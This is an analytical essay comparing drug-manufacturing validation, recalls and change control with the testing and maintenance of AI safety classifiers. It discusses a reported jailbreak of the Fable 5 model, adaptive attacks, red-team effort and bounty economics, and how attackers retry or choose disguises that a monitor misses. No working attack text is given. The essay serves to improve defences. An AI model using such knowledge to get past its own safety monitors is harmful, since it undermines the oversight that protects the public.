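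Anthropic's own tests give the objection some support. 凤凰网 reports that using self-assessment to block attacks in real time reduced the attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%. The article attributes this to feedback from blocking, because attackers can see which message was blocked and try another. When self-assessment runs offline, they don't learn that the model has flagged them. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't rule out O'Shei's. A developer could separate the two explanations by replaying successful jailbreaks without giving the attacker any feedback, then comparing the number flagged by self-assessment with the number flagged by an independent classifier.

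### An alarm, an audit and a gate

Continued process verification also requires a routine for deciding whether an alarm is real and whether the process still meets its standard. For safety classifiers, the most complete published example is Sandoval and Topcu's regime-conditional verification. It adds two small probes to an existing classifier, one to estimate the probability that a "safe" verdict is wrong and one to do the same for an "unsafe" verdict. If a probe puts the probability of error above 50%, the system reverses the verdict. Across three classifiers and two datasets, this caught between 29% and 81% of the harmful items that the classifiers had labeled safe.

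The same estimates serve as a warning of drift. The system counts how often the probes have low confidence in a verdict, and a CUSUM test raises an alarm when that happens persistently more often than in normal traffic. Nobody has to label the traffic until then. After an alarm, the maintenance cycle works as follows:

1. The operator audits 300 fresh items, labels them according to its written policy and uses them to update the probes.
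2. The updated system faces an acceptance gate of 300 other labelled items. It passes if neither its miss rate nor its false positive rate is more than five percentage points worse than before the drift.
3. If it fails, the operator adds another 300 labels to the audit and tries again, up to four attempts in total.
4. If all four fail, the operator retrains the classifier itself.

This is close to what a drug maker would want, because the operator sets the standard before a problem occurs and can't call a repair successful just because someone made it.

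Sandoval and Topcu tested the alarm on Llama Guard 3, an openly available safety classifier. They added one unfamiliar category of harm at a time to recorded traffic and gradually raised its share from zero to 30%. The alarm went off in all 100 runs, typically when the new category had reached 11.5% of traffic. It also went off in 14 of 90 runs without any drift. A simpler test, which compares the distribution of the classifier's scores with its earlier distribution, also detected the drift in all 100 runs. It was a little slower, typically detecting the new category at 13.4% of traffic, but raised no false alarms. An operator worried about false alarms might therefore prefer the simpler test.

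In a separate experiment, the cycle repaired 79 of 100 drift episodes without retraining the classifier, usually with 600 labels in total. With as many labels as the data could supply, it repaired 87. "Repaired" means only that the system passed the gate. In 35 of the 79 repairs, the update didn't reduce the miss rate on held-out data compared with the old probes.

The gate is also rather loose. With 300 items, the measured miss rate has a standard error of three to seven percentage points, about as large as the tolerance. If the standard error is five points, an update whose true miss rate is eight points worse than the standard has about a 27% chance of passing that part of the gate. Up to four updates can be tested against the same gate, so a poor system may have more than one chance to pass. A developer could tighten the gate by using several thousand items, but this would require much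 more labelling.

At a frontier developer, the method would have to detect a much smaller change. If the developer handled a million exchanges a day, 11.5% would be 115,000 exchanges, while the jailbreak in the earlier example accounts for 40. More traffic would let the test detect smaller changes, but probably not changes that small. If the probes had low confidence in 1% of ordinary verdicts, there would be about 10,000 such verdicts a day, with a standard deviation of about 100, so another 40 would not stand out. Weekends and news events would add further variation.

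Sandoval and Topcu acknowledge the other limits. They simulated the drift on a fixed schedule, with one category of harm at a time and no attacker trying to avoid detection. Their data consisted of single exchanges in English, and they ran the full cycle on only one classifier. Drift in live traffic may start suddenly, mix several kinds of harm or fade before anyone finishes an audit.

They also ran five sequences of successive campaigns. After each repair, the operator added the latest attack to the baseline that the alarm treated as normal. In the longest sequence, attacks eventually made up more than half of that baseline. Two of the five sequences ended with a campaign that raised no alarm, so no audit followed and nobody could tell whether it had done harm. An operator could avoid this by auditing on a fixed schedule as well as after alarms, and by keeping a copy of the original baseline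 for comparison.

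## What happens when a released monitor fails?

An alarm or an outsider's report may reveal that a monitor already in use is missing things it should catch. Drug makers follow a set sequence for the equivalent problem, such as learning that tablets they have sold contain too little of the active ingredient. *Production record review*, a rule in the eCFR (the US government's online edition of its regulations), requires the company to investigate even though the batch has left the warehouse. The company must also examine any other batches and products that the same fault may have affected, and keep a written record of its conclusions and follow-up.

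The investigators look for the root cause. In ICH Q10, a guideline on quality systems, the FDA asks for more effort where the risk is greater. The guideline pairs corrective action, which deals with the fault, with preventive action, which makes similar faults less likely. If a worn blade in a mixer caused the weak tablets, replacing the blade is corrective, and inspecting the blades of every mixer on a schedule is preventive. The company should decide how it will judge a change before making it, then check that the change worked and didn't harm quality. After a substantial change, the company may also need to requalify the process by repeating some or all of its qualification tests before it sells the product again.

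A company doesn't have to finish its investigation before recalling tablets already sold, according to the FDA's *Initiation of Voluntary Recalls Under 21 CFR Part 7, Subpart C* (2022). Under the definitions in eCFR's *Title 21*, a recall can be either a removal or a correction, such as a repair made where the product already is. Switching off an AI model would be a removal, and replacing its classifier would be a correction.

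Most recalls are voluntary. The FDA can order a recall of food, medical devices or biological products, but the list in its 2021 procedures manual doesn't include ordinary drugs. For those, it can formally request a recall and, if the company refuses, seek a seizure or an injunction.

### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It also released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted cybersecurity partners. Researchers at Amazon then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

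The US government learned of Amazon's report and on 12 June imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. The order also applied to foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the order the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

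The government restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that blocked the technique described in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

### Was the suspension justified?

The administration treated the bypass as a matter of national security because hostile actors might use it too. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, says that officials described the source as a "highly credible trusted partner" and acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access to the model. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei,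 had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. A drug regulator would also turn to its other legal powers if its request for a recall failed.

The government's case for acting quickly was reasonable. By Anthropic's own account, Mythos 5 can find and exploit vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. The safeguards keep those abilities from Fable 5's users. Three days after launch, someone had found a gap in them, and nobody outside the company could be sure how large it was.

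Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and said it had received only verbal evidence. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) links to a 15 June news story in which cybersecurity experts urged the government to lift the ban. Anthropic's best evidence came later, when it gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration.

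This is strong evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere, but weaker evidence about what the technique can extract, because the researchers may have stopped after a few easy examples. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos-level models, but it hasn't published a test on harder targets. It could have collected 60 vulnerabilities that Mythos 5 finds and weaker models miss, and tried the technique on each. If Fable 5 had found none of them, the rule of three would put the technique's success rate on such targets below about 5%.

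Anthropic also says that the technique worked only on requests in its safety margin, which are probably harmless but blocked as a precaution. A drug maker would investigate a tablet that failed its own stricter limit but met the legal one, though it would have no legal reason to recall the batch.

The export controls were also a poor substitute for a recall. They restricted access by nationality, although a jailbreak works equally well for users of any nationality. They also covered Mythos 5, although a bypass of Fable 5's safeguards revealed little about Mythos 5, which already had fewer safeguards. Officials may simply have wanted to keep foreign users from accessing the underlying model. A formal FDA recall request must specify the violation and the health hazard, whereas Anthropic said it had no detailed written support for the order. The published evidence supports a pause of a few days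 better than 18 days of controls, though the government may have had unpublished evidence.

### A patch or a root-cause fix?

Anthropic's figure of over 99% applies to the specific technique in Amazon's report. It shows that the company corrected the reported fault, but not that it found the cause. The old classifier might have missed the technique because its training data contained nothing similar, which would call for new examples. The written rules might have wrongly allowed the technique, which would call for new rules, or the threshold might have been too high, which would call for a lower one. Anthropic says only that it trained an improved classifier to target the behaviour in the report.

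The increase in false positives makes the figure harder to interpret, because the new classifier may flag more requests of every kind. To find out, Anthropic could set the old and new classifiers to the same false positive rate on ordinary coding requests and compare their misses.

It would also need to know whether the fix works on attacks that nobody has reported yet. Anthropic described a suitable test in its ASL-3 report of May 2025. The company split about 16,000 prompts from earlier red-teaming into two halves by date. A language model wrote variations on the attacks in the first half, and Anthropic trained a classifier on them. The success rate of the attacks in the second half fell from 11% to 0.53%.

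Splitting by date is a good design because a fix also has to work on later attacks. The result suggests that training on one set of jailbreaks blocks more than exact copies of them. But both halves came from the same red-teaming data, so many of the later attacks were probably refinements of earlier ones, and the fix might do less well against a new attacker with a different approach. The fix also had a drawback, as in June 2026. False positives on one set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic expected that adding harmless advanced biology to the training data would reduce them.

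A monitor's failure may have no complete root-cause fix, unlike a worn blade that a factory can replace. A classifier learns an approximate boundary from examples, and CNAS argues that attackers will always be able to find gaps in it. Anthropic agrees that full robustness is probably impossible. It is fairer to judge a fix by whether it also stops related attack techniques and whether the developer has become better at finding new ones.

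Anthropic did take some preventive action. It promised a team to watch its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock, and it offered government testers earlier access to both new models and their safeguards. A drug maker would also have to check related products, but Anthropic didn't say in its account of the fix whether it had tried the technique on its other classifiers. Nor did it explain why testing before release hadn't prevented the problem. According to CNAS, Anthropic wrote in its documentation for Fable 5 that the UK's AI Security Institute had developed a jailbreak within hours and extended it to longer, multi-step tasks within days. The company therefore knew before Amazon's report that skilled testers could get past its safeguards, and an investigation should have examined why its release criteria allowed for that.

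As for requalification, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards from before and after the fix. Anthropic reports that the centre's researchers agree that both versions are "extraordinarily strong". An outside test is valuable, but the same verdict on both versions can't show that the fix improved the safeguards.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Part of the trouble in June was that Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to describe how bad a jailbreak was. In early July, Anthropic published Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), a draft scale that it had worked on with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes.

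| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can already do the same | Speeds up even experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Took months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | Already public |

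The assessor adds the four scores and converts the total into one of five levels: informational (CJS-0), low, medium, high or critical (CJS-4). Each level is supposed to be several times more serious than the one below. If each step meant a factor of five, a critical jailbreak would be 125 times as serious as a low one.

Adding scores makes sense on a scale like this for the same reason it does with viral reduction factors, because adding logarithms multiplies the underlying quantities. The harm from a jailbreak depends roughly on how much it helps an attacker, multiplied by how many tasks it works on and how many people can use it. If it gives no help, the product is zero. Likewise, under the draft, the assessor stops and records CJS-0 when capability gain scores zero.

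Adding scores can still understate some dangers. A secret technique that finds one devastating flaw in widely used software gets the top score for capability gain but zero for breadth and discoverability, so its total could be lower than that of a public trick that helps modestly with many tasks. The draft therefore lets the assessor raise the calculated level, but not lower it. The assessor might raise it because of a single severe output, for instance, or because no fix is likely soon.

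The raise-only rule should make it harder for a company to play down an embarrassing finding. The rule offers little protection if the company also chooses the four scores, because the company can get a lower level by scoring one axis lower. The rule also allows a later assessment to reach a lower level. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw then would have been severe. Today every scanner detects it, so the same behaviour would be rated CJS-0.

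Measuring capability gain against existing tools is sensible for one finding at a time, but it could understate the danger across an industry. If attackers could jailbreak four companies' models to do the same dangerous task, each company could cite the other three models as existing tools and score its own capability gain as zero, even though the task would be just as dangerous.

By Anthropic's account of June, the Amazon bypass would also be CJS-0, because weaker models could do everything in the report. An official who thought the technique could reach harder vulnerabilities would score it much higher. The draft doesn't settle that disagreement, because it doesn't specify how hard an assessor must try to find the worst a technique can do.

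### Comparison with drug recall classes

The FDA assigns each recall to one of three classes. FindLaw's *Health hazard evaluation and recall classification*, which reproduces the regulation, lists what a committee of FDA scientists must consider beforehand.

| | Recall classes | Cyber Jailbreak Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Most serious | Class I: a reasonable probability of death or serious harm | CJS-4: critical |
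| Intermediate | Class II: temporary or reversible harm, or a remote chance of serious harm | CJS-3, 2 and 1: high, medium and low |
| Least serious | Class III: harm is unlikely | CJS-0: informational |
| Evidence | Injuries so far, the people most at risk, the seriousness and likelihood of harm | Scores on the four axes |
| Assessor | FDA scientists | Not named in the draft |
| Time allowed | Normally two working days | Not set |

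Recall classes are cruder, but they have some features worth copying. The committee considers whether anyone has already been hurt, whereas none of the four CJS axes counts actual attacks. The committee also has a deadline and must reassess when new injury reports arrive, at least every two weeks if they keep coming. Reassessment is especially important for jailbreaks because a secret technique becomes easy to discover as soon as someone posts it publicly.

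The FDA also reuses earlier evaluations when a similar product has much the same defect, which helps keep its decisions consistent. Anthropic has begun to collect similar precedents. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two of its worked examples. A publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4, and a harmless demonstration of a database attack, taken from common tutorials, is rated CJS-0. Few people would disagree about these two, so real cases between them would be more useful as precedents.

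A severity rating is most useful when it leads to a specific response. Anthropic has committed to a response only for the worst jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cripple power grids. In those cases, it would start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it had confirmed the severity. CNAS proposes a rival scale that also has four axes, including how well a jailbreak holds up over long tasks in which the model acts by itself. As the risk rises, the responses go from patching the jailbreak, to correcting the safeguards more widely and limiting access to users with verified identities, to cutting off public access. If the government and Anthropic had had such a set of graded responses in June, they would have had intermediate options to discuss before the model went offline for everyone.

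### How long a fix takes

In its ASL-3 report, Anthropic divided its responses to jailbreaks into two tiers. The first is to adjust a classifier, which it can often do within 1 to 10 days. The second is to develop a new kind of defence, which takes weeks to months and may be necessary if an attack reveals a fundamental weakness. Training and evaluating a new classifier takes only a few hours, but deploying it can take days. The Fable 5 fix is an imperfect test of these estimates because the 18 days of controls included negotiations with the government, and because the ASL-3 report concerned weapons rather than cybersecurity.

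The number of failures a developer can tolerate depends on how quickly it fixes each one. Anthropic expected highly effective public jailbreaks to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. The share of days with such a jailbreak is roughly the number of new ones per day multiplied by the number of days each one lasts. Under a limit of one day in ten, a developer that fixes each jailbreak in one day can tolerate a new one every 10 days. If each fix takes 10 days, it can tolerate only one every 100 days. A single jailbreak that needed a new defence and kept working for 60 days would use up the allowance for 600 days.

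The report also set a deadline for broader problems. If Anthropic learned of a change that could materially weaken its argument for the safeguards, a designated officer would investigate and take corrective action within 30 days. Thirty days seems slow if the change is a public universal jailbreak, since the company believed someone would need weeks or months of help to develop a weapon.

### Revising the biology and cybersecurity safeguards

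A monitor can also fail by blocking too much. When Fable 5 launched, the system blocked almost all biology questions, including some about lab results, symptoms and schoolwork, and passed them to a less capable model. Anthropic did this deliberately to avoid delaying the model's general release by weeks or months while it refined the classifier.

The revision of 7 August, which cut these blocks by about 85%, looks more like a root-cause fix than the June one. The classifier was blocking harmless questions because its rules were too broad, and Anthropic changed the rules. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research. ICH Q10 tells drug makers to confirm that a change did no harm, but Anthropic's announcement doesn't include the figures that would show whether the new classifier missed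 more harmful requests.

With the next version, Fable 5.1, Anthropic also relaxed its cybersecurity safeguards, and users of its coding tool could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. Some of that reduction came from a rule change that allowed the model to look for software vulnerabilities. The classifier was now right to allow some requests that it had previously been right to block, so the 60% doesn't measure how much better it had become at distinguishing permitted requests from prohibited ones.

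Anthropic reported finding no critical-severity jailbreak of the new safeguards, which leaves open whether testers found any rated high, the next level down. The new rules also permit much of what alarmed the government in June, though the safeguards still redirect requests to write exploits.

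## Does the method hold when attackers adapt?

A drug maker can test 60 tablets and draw conclusions about the other million because nothing makes faults more likely in the tablets it didn't test. The statistics of process validation depend on this. Later production may vary, and the FDA warns that a process will probably meet sources of variation that its maker had never detected. But nobody chooses that variation to defeat the tests, and leaving humidity out of them doesn't make a humid summer more likely.

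A safety monitor's false positive rate this month is a reasonable guide to next month's, because people who send harmless requests, such as a student asking about acids, aren't trying to trigger the classifier. This isn't true of the miss rate, because people who send harmful requests are looking for ones that get through.

### What a 99.9% block rate leaves out

Suppose a monitor blocks 99.9% of a fixed set of 10,000 attacks, and that the attacks come in three styles.

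| Style of attack | Share of the test set | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 60% | 0% |
| Well-known disguises | 39.9% | 0% |
| One unusual disguise | 0.1% | 100% |

The overall miss rate is 0.6 × 0 + 0.399 × 0 + 0.001 × 1, or 0.1%. The tester chose the shares in the middle column, but an attacker can choose different ones. Someone who has discovered the unusual disguise will use only that, and the monitor will miss every attack. A fixed test measures the average miss rate over the tester's mix of attacks, while a persistent attacker looks for the style with the highest miss rate. A larger sample doesn't help, because ten million attacks in the same proportions would give the same 0.1% miss rate with a narrower confidence interval.

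If there were 1,000 equally plausible styles and the attacker tried them in random order, finding the right one would take about 500 attempts on average. If each reply revealed which half of the remaining styles contained the right one, ten attempts would be enough, since 2^10 is 1,024. Real replies reveal much less, but even a refusal gives the attacker some help.

Retrying raises an attacker's chance of success even if they learn nothing from failed attempts. If each attempt independently has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 63% after 1,000 attempts and 95% after 3,000.

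In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026) tried to separate the effect of repeated attempts from the effect of learning from the model's replies. They protected a small open model by adding safety instructions to each prompt and having the model review its own replies. Attacks succeeded on 9.7% of 300 harmful requests in a fixed benchmark, but on 45% when another small model could make ten attempts at each. In a smaller experiment with 100 requests, an attacker that was told only that it had failed, and saw none of the replies, still succeeded on 41, which suggests that most of the increase came from repeated attempts.

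If ten attempts were independent and each had a 9.7% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 64% of the time. The actual figure was lower, probably because some requests were much harder than others. On a second model, the fixed benchmark ranked two defences in the wrong order, so a developer relying on it could have picked the weaker one. We can learn little about frontier systems from these percentages, because both the defences and the attacker were far weaker than those a frontier developer deals with.

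Retrying is also riskier on a live service than in a benchmark. Hundreds of blocked requests from one account should alert the developer, who can close the account. Red-teamers with free, unlimited attempts have an advantage that most real attackers lack.

### Testing until the monitor fails

The FDA doesn't generally expect manufacturers to test a process until it fails, whereas developers pay red-teamers to do that. The FDA's position makes sense for a factory. If a mixer overheats at 300 revolutions per minute and the operators run it at 100, the company only needs to know that it is safe at 100 and at speeds somewhat above and below, because nobody will secretly run it at 300. A monitor's users can subject it to any conditions they can create with a prompt, so a failure that somebody can find matters just as much when it is far from ordinary use.

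Even long red-teaming can miss weaknesses that others find later. Red-teamers spent thousands of hours on an early version of Anthropic's constitutional classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues later tested classifiers of the same generation further and found two classes of attack that could get past them. These attacks also made the guarded model less capable, and so less useful to an attacker. One attack reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions from 74% to 32%, and another reduced it to 49%. The researchers were worried by the difference between the two results, since it suggests that attackers could find other attacks that reduce accuracy less.

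The company then changed the design, but experts outside its bounty programme, using automated tools, still found universal jailbreaks for a later version.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that testers from the US and British governments also found weaknesses in several versions of its classifiers, both before and after release. Anthropic patched some of these, but one universal jailbreak led it to restructure its safeguards because a patch would have fixed only one example of a wider weakness. The testers also built an automated system that gradually turned a mediocre jailbreak into an effective universal one. They had help that an ordinary attacker wouldn't get, including the classifiers' scores, internal documentation and unprotected versions of the models, so their results are better evidence that weaknesses exist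 than of how quickly an outsider would find them.

Wider research also supports this. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks that got past 12 published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time. The original papers for most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

Developers don't dispute the general point. Kramár and colleagues, who worked on the probes for Gemini, describe inputs designed to cause errors as an unsolved problem in machine learning. In its May 2025 report, Anthropic said it expected jailbreakers to develop techniques for classifier-guarded models, which were still uncommon. It also expected defenders to improve, and said it was not yet clear which side would benefit more.

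### Heparin

A defender of process validation could reply that drug makers have adversaries too, and point to the contamination of heparin, a blood thinner extracted from pig intestines. In January 2008, US health officials learned that dialysis patients were having severe allergic reactions. Investigators linked the reactions to heparin from Baxter Healthcare, whose active ingredient came from China. In March, the FDA identified the contaminant as oversulfated chondroitin sulfate, a chemically modified form of a common dietary supplement.

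Somebody had apparently added it to make money. According to Pew Charitable Trusts, it cost nearly 100 times less to produce than heparin. The FDA's Janet Woodcock told reporters that it also mimics heparin's activity, so it appeared to be heparin in the standard tests, according to BioPharm International. Those tests included one that measured how well a sample prevented clotting.

The official rules required both the producer of the ingredient and the maker of the finished drug to run the standard tests. Nelson (2008) told a committee of the US House of Representatives that these tests had not detected the contaminant. The second round of testing gave little extra protection because it missed the same thing as the first. Similarly, a second monitor adds little protection if it misses the same attacks as the first.

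Pharmaceutical Online's *U.S. Pharmacopeia Aiding FDA In Improved Tests For Heparin Contamination* (2008) quotes the chief executive of the United States Pharmacopeia (USP), the non-profit body that sets the tests. He explained that the tests looked for known impurities left by production or ageing, not for unfamiliar substances that somebody might add by accident or on purpose. The tests were therefore not designed to catch someone trying to evade them.

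PBS (2008) reported 81 heparin-related deaths between November 2007 and February 2008. But GAO's *Food and Drug Administration* (2010), an audit for Congress, found that the FDA could not establish whether contaminated heparin had caused any of the deaths it analysed, partly because the patients had other serious conditions.

The FDA published screening tests on 6 March, two months after the first report. *The US regulatory and pharmacopeia response to the global heparin contamination crisis* (2016) describes how USP then revised the official tests in three stages, the last taking effect in 2014. The revised tests examine heparin's chemical structure, its electric charge, the weights of its molecules and its effect on two clotting enzymes. A fake would now have to match the real drug in all four respects. By June 2010, the FDA had collected 141 samples of imported heparin and found the contaminant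 in three.

The heparin case shows that testers can recover from a successful attack, and that several tests that work in different ways are harder to fool than one. Developers can do the same by combining different kinds of monitors. But chemists know what real heparin looks like, so their tests can reject fakes that nobody has thought of yet. Harmless conversations have no common signature to test for, so a monitor that rejected everything unfamiliar would block many innocent people.

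The regulators also had some control over suppliers. The FDA put seven establishments on a list that allowed it to detain their heparin at the border without examining it, and the establishments appeared to stop shipping to the United States. An AI company can close an attacker's account, but the attacker can open another much more easily than a supplier can build another heparin plant.

The heparin fraud came to light because patients had allergic reactions and clinics reported them. Even so, when Baxter's supplier retested its heparin in 2008, it found contamination dating back to 2006. A jailbreak produces no comparable symptoms that would reveal it.

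### Tylenol

In 1982, seven people in the Chicago area died after taking Tylenol capsules that someone had laced with cyanide. Smithsonian Magazine's *The 1982 Tylenol Terror Shattered American Consumer Innocence* notes that few over-the-counter medicines had protective seals at the time, and that nobody knows for sure who the poisoner was. Better process validation would not have prevented the deaths, because the cyanide came from tampering rather than a manufacturing fault.

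The FDA responded within weeks by requiring packages that would visibly show if someone had opened them. FDA's *Tamper-Evident Packaging Requirements for Over-the-Counter Human Drug Products* (1998) describes the later poisonings and rule changes. Two-piece capsules remained vulnerable, and three more people died in 1986. In 1989 the agency required two protective features on packages of these capsules, or one if the capsule itself was sealed. Two people died in 1991 from cyanide in Sudafed capsules. The package had met the standard and showed many conspicuous signs of tampering. In 1998 the agency required seals on all two-piece capsules sold without a prescription.

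The FDA replaced the term "tamper-resistant" with "tamper-evident" because no package is tamper-proof and it didn't want consumers to think otherwise. This may be the most useful idea for AI monitors. A developer that can't stop every jailbreak can use stored logs and offline monitoring to try to make sure that successful ones leave evidence.

A weakness of this comparison is that the user of a jailbreak already knows about it and wants to keep it secret, so the company has to do all the checking itself, across millions of conversations. People about to swallow a capsule, by contrast, have a strong reason to look for a broken seal, although the Sudafed case shows that even they may not notice one.

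The FDA also considered and rejected measurable performance standards for the packaging, because it feared they might rank technologies too early and it wanted to leave room for innovation. An inspector would therefore judge whether a package showed visible evidence of tampering, without measuring how long a determined person would need to defeat it. The drug industry's experience with poisoners is a good argument for layers of protection, but it doesn't give developers a number to use in place of the miss rate.

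### Hours and dollars per break

One possible replacement is the effort needed to break the monitor. Anthropic estimated that the four people who got through all eight questions in its February 2025 public challenge needed at least 33 hours each, with an average of 50. That average leaves out everyone who failed. Participants spent about 3,700 hours in total, or 925 per success. A validation report should include both the average time successful attackers took and the total hours all participants spent per success.

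It should also state the number of testers, because a developer could delay the first break, and so make its monitor look stronger, by inviting fewer people. Suppose each tester needs 500 hours on average to break the monitor and has the same chance of success in every hour. With ten testers working in parallel, the first break would come after about 50 hours on average, and with a hundred it would come after about five.

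In 1,736 hours of testing, red-teamers found no jailbreak that got Anthropic's newest published system to answer all eight questions. By the rule of three, the true rate could be as high as one such jailbreak per 580 hours of similar work. Hours of human work will become a less useful measure of testing effort as automated red-teaming improves, so the report should also describe the testers' tools.

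An attacker who has found a universal jailbreak still has work to do. In the public challenge, participants who already had seven answers needed at least three more hours of active effort to get the eighth. If every further answer took three hours, 50 more would take 150 hours. A developer could measure the time per answer separately by giving a successful red-teamer new questions and timing each answer.

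Anthropic also offered a bounty of up to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak. A skilled red-teamer who was certain to succeed in about 50 hours would earn up to $520 an hour, which is excellent pay. At one success per 925 hours, however, the expected pay is only about $28 an hour. The comparison is rough because the challenge and the bounty involved different classifiers, but it suggests that a bounty may go unclaimed simply because the best testers have better offers.

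Anthropic recognised part of this problem and planned to count the programme's active red-teamers and look for black markets in jailbreaks, because a jailbreak that sells for more than the bounty may never reach the company. Black-market prices might be a better measure than the bounty if researchers could observe them reliably. A monitor offers little protection if universal jailbreaks for it sell for $200, even if its miss rate on a fixed test is low.

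Making an attack expensive works best against people who want money. Whoever adulterated the heparin would presumably have had no reason to do it if a convincing fake had cost more than the real drug. A cost of $26,000 would probably deter a curious student but not a well-funded group that wants to build a weapon. And once someone publishes a jailbreak, others can use it for almost nothing.

### How long each break lasts

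The cost per jailbreak is more informative when the developer also considers how quickly each one is fixed. Suppose an amateur needs 60 days of help to develop a weapon, and each new jailbreak costs $26,000. The table shows how the total cost depends on how long each jailbreak works.

| Working life of each jailbreak | Jailbreaks needed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 60 | $1,560,000 |
| 10 days | 6 | $156,000 |
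| 60 days | 1 | $26,000 |

By this measure, a developer that cuts its repair time from ten days to one makes an attack ten times as expensive, even if its classifier is no harder to break. The increase would be smaller if each fix were so narrow that the attacker could get around it cheaply, and there would be no increase if the attacker's jailbreak stayed secret. Anthropic thought it unlikely that a lone attacker would find a jailbreak long before bounty hunters and other jailbreakers did. That is plausible for amateurs but less plausible for a government with its own experts.

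The developer should therefore count time from the first known use of a jailbreak, as well as from the day someone reported it. In the heparin case, the FDA had a screening test two months after the first report, but more than a year after the contamination began. The developer may be able to search stored logs for earlier uses, at least where customers allow it to keep them.

### An expiry date for validation

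Drug makers set a medicine's expiry date by storing samples and testing them at intervals to see how quickly they deteriorate. The FDA sets no expiry date for process validation, though it expects companies to review their equipment periodically and decide whether to requalify it. An expiry date makes sense for a monitor's validation even if the monitor and the model don't change, because attackers keep learning.

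Choosing the date is difficult because nobody knows how many hours outside attackers put in. Suppose attackers about as skilled as the participants in the public challenge work a total of 30 hours a day. At 925 hours per break, they would find a jailbreak about once a month, and the chance that they had found one would reach 25% after nine days. At three hours a day, it would reach 25% after three months. A developer can't calculate the date from assumed hours, but a validity period of several years would be hard to defend.

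A developer could measure the ageing more directly by keeping a frozen copy of the monitor it qualified and giving it to new testers every few months. If the effort per break fell from 900 hours to 300, the attackers must have improved, since the monitor hadn't changed. The developer could then shorten the validity period for its current monitor. The developer would need several breaks each time for a reliable estimate, which could be expensive.

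In May 2025, Anthropic committed to reassessing the case for its safeguards at least once a year, and to investigating important changes in between. A year looks too long for a fixed validity period. Four months after making that commitment, the company reported that government testers had found weaknesses in released classifiers, and Cunningham and colleagues published the two new classes of attack in January 2026. Under a 90-day limit, the company would have to renew its evidence four times a year, and outsiders wouldn't have to prove that the old evidence was out of date. A confirmed universal jailbreak should end the period immediately.

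A short time limit on the evidence could become a formality if the company repeated tests it already knew the monitor would pass. Renewal should therefore require new attacks and at least some new testers. The company would also need to decide in advance what happens if the evidence expires before the new tests are complete. Switching off the model would usually be excessive, so the company could instead widen the classifier's safety margin, as Anthropic did for Fable 5, or limit the most dangerous subjects to vetted users until the results arrive.

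## What must be tested again when the model or the monitor changes?

Changes the developer makes can also make evidence about a monitor out of date. Within two weeks, a developer may retrain the classifier, raise the threshold and replace the model that the classifier monitors. Repeating the whole qualification after each change would be impractical, but a developer that repeats none of it will soon be relying on tests of a system it no longer runs.

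Drug makers have the same problem and handle it through change control, a procedure in which a company describes, justifies and approves a proposed change and, where needed, tests it before use. Deciding how much to test is the hard part.

### Grading a change

A drug company that replaces a worn pump with an identical one may only have to record the change, but it may have to wait for a regulator's permission before moving production to a new factory. Lachman Consultants' *Q12 Technical and Regulatory Considerations for Pharmaceutical Product Lifecycle Management* (2018) describes three levels of risk. The riskiest changes need approval beforehand, moderate ones need only a notice to the regulator, and the least risky are kept in the company's own records, with some also listed in an annual report.

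Q12 is a guideline from ICH, the body through which regulators and drug companies agree on common technical rules. Its annexes split the middle level into moderate and low notifications, which makes four grades. The grade of a change can vary with the region, the type of product and how well the company has shown that it understands its process. Good design work in stage 1 can therefore lower the grade of later changes.

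After a significant change, the company usually has to show comparability. It tests the product made before the change alongside the product made after it. The two don't have to be identical, but any differences must not make the drug less safe or effective.

Comparability is easier to test for a monitor than for a tablet, because a developer can give the old and new versions the same exchanges. Suppose the developer runs both versions on 5,000 stored attacks and gets these invented results.

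| | New version catches | New version misses |
|---|---|---|
| Old version catches | 4,860 | 40 |
| Old version misses | 50 | 50 |

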